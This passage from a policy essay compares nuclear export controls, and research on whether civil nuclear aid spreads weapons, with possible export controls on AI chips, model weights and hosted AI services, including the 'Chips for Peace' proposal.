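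Matthew Kroenig studied only what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, and he also found a link with the spread of nuclear weapons. If only these transfers are dangerous, suppliers can sell reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold these technologies and designs, though that separation is harder to make if Fuhrmann is right.

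Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2010). Any study of this kind has difficulty establishing cause and effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civil nuclear help. Suppliers' choice of recipients can also skew the results. In separate work, Fuhrmann found that suppliers use nuclear help to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Such countries may be in dangerous regions and want weapons for that reason. Washington's generosity to the Emirates during the war with Iran fits the same pattern.

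Miller asked instead whether countries that build nuclear power plants are more likely to seek weapons. His data have one entry per country per year from 1954 to 2000, about 6,200 in all. For each entry, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began a weapons program the following year. Multiplying his percentages by the number of entries gives the approximate number of programs.

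| Situation in a given year | Entries | Chance of starting a weapons program | Programs started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons program. When reactors under construction are also counted, countries with a nuclear power program were more than twice as likely as others to start a weapons program. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nuclear power had no effect.

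Richer, more industrial countries can more easily afford both reactors and bombs, so Miller then accounted for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. He ran nine versions of the analysis. Nuclear power was associated with a lower risk of seeking weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. One version that counted reactors under construction and accounted for wealth and industry still put the odds of seeking weapons 40% higher for countries with a nuclear power program. In the same version, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

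These results are fragile because there were so few weapons programs. If one more country with a working reactor had started a program, the rate for that group would have doubled to 0.34%, above the rate for countries without a working reactor. Miller acknowledges that this rarity limits his tests, but argues that a strong effect should still have left clearer signs.

Nuclear power did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had a nuclear power program succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight without one (38%). North Korea is counted in the second group but is hard to classify. Moving it to the first would change the success rates to 50% and 29%, which would look much worse for nuclear exports.

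Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a plant. Fuhrmann also counted research reactors and training as assistance, while Miller left them out. A small program may teach scientists useful skills without attracting much attention or making the country dependent on imports.

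Miller explains his result by noting that foreign intelligence agencies watch nuclear power programs closely and that sanctions can cut off their fuel. A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better with a secret program. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq's path to a weapon depended on getting a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed and was probably a few years from a basic bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

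These restraints were partly a result of policy, so Miller's findings don't show that exports without conditions would have been safe. Export terms probably explain only part of why just nine countries have nuclear weapons today. CNAS (2026) credits international treaties and American promises to defend allies, which gave countries such as Japan less reason to want a bomb.

### Which restraints work for AI?

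Nuclear inspectors rely on a kind of balance sheet. For each period they calculate:

missing material = starting stock + deliveries − shipments − final stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If inspectors find only 102, 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. The same method works for chips, as Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed showed. It fails for model weights because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing even if the weights are already in another country.

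Nuclear fuel also gives a supplier faster leverage than chips do. A typical power plant replaces about a third of its fuel every 18 months to two years, and without new fuel it eventually has to shut down. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programs but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. AI chips keep working for years, so a buyer cut off from new ones would fall behind commercially but could still run any dangerous model it already had.

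The market for advanced chips is even more concentrated than the market for reactors. Companies from five countries (the United States, China, France, Russia and South Korea) build most power reactors, while American companies design most of the AI chips used outside China. This gives the US government more influence over a large data center than over a nuclear plant, though it has far less influence over open-weight models.

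Large data centers, like reactors, are easy to find by satellite. But a power reactor cannot make a bomb by itself, so suppliers can sell the reactor and refuse to sell the enrichment or reprocessing plant. Suppliers can't separate safe AI chips from dangerous ones in this way, because the same chips can run a harmless model or be used to remove another model's refusals. Hosted access comes closest to separating the benefit from the danger. It is like selling a country electricity from a plant across the border. The supplier keeps control of the plant, which makes the arrangement safer but also makes governments that want independence dislike it.

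Nuclear suppliers also knew what they wanted to prevent. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. India's test was easy to detect and gave suppliers a reason to act within a year. Governments have not agreed which AI abilities are too dangerous to spread, and criminals might use a stolen model for months before anyone noticed. Agreement should be easiest on biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty already bans.

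### "Chips for Peace" and its critics

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems, with authority to inspect them and test their safety. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe developed the comparison with exports further in a 2024 Lawfare essay called "Chips for Peace". He proposed that the United States and its allies make three commitments:

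1. They would regulate the development and use of the most advanced AI in their own countries.
2. They would share its benefits widely, including with countries that could not build it themselves.
3. They would use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undermining the first two commitments.

O'Keefe's plan would require more of suppliers than most American export programs do, because members would also have to regulate their own AI developers. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the shared rules would make it harder for members to undercut one another.

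Chinese open-weight models are the biggest practical obstacle to a supplier group for AI. The nuclear supplier group of the 1970s included both superpowers, while O'Keefe would begin with the United States and its allies. A buyer that disliked their safety terms could use a Chinese model instead.

A different objection, based on Fuhrmann's findings, is that sharing the benefits could spread the means to do harm. Training engineers in 100 countries would help them build medical tools, but some could use the same skills to remove a model's safeguards. The members O'Keefe describes could reduce this risk by offering hosted services instead of model weights.

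Supporters of nuclear exports disagree about how much a supplier's market share matters. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center on Miller's research warns that the United States loses influence over nuclear rules as its industry shrinks. *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, doubts that a stronger American industry would necessarily raise standards worldwide, and notes that Russia and China have joined most of the same nuclear agreements. This doubt is even more relevant to AI, where no comparable agreements bind suppliers.

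Time is a further problem for anyone who wants to copy the nuclear system. Suppliers took 39 years from Eisenhower's speech to agree that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, and the IAEA took another five to complete the Additional Protocol. Reactors last for decades, so governments could still apply many of the later rules to plants they had already sold. If rules for AI took as long to write, a chip sold today would be obsolete long before they could apply to it.
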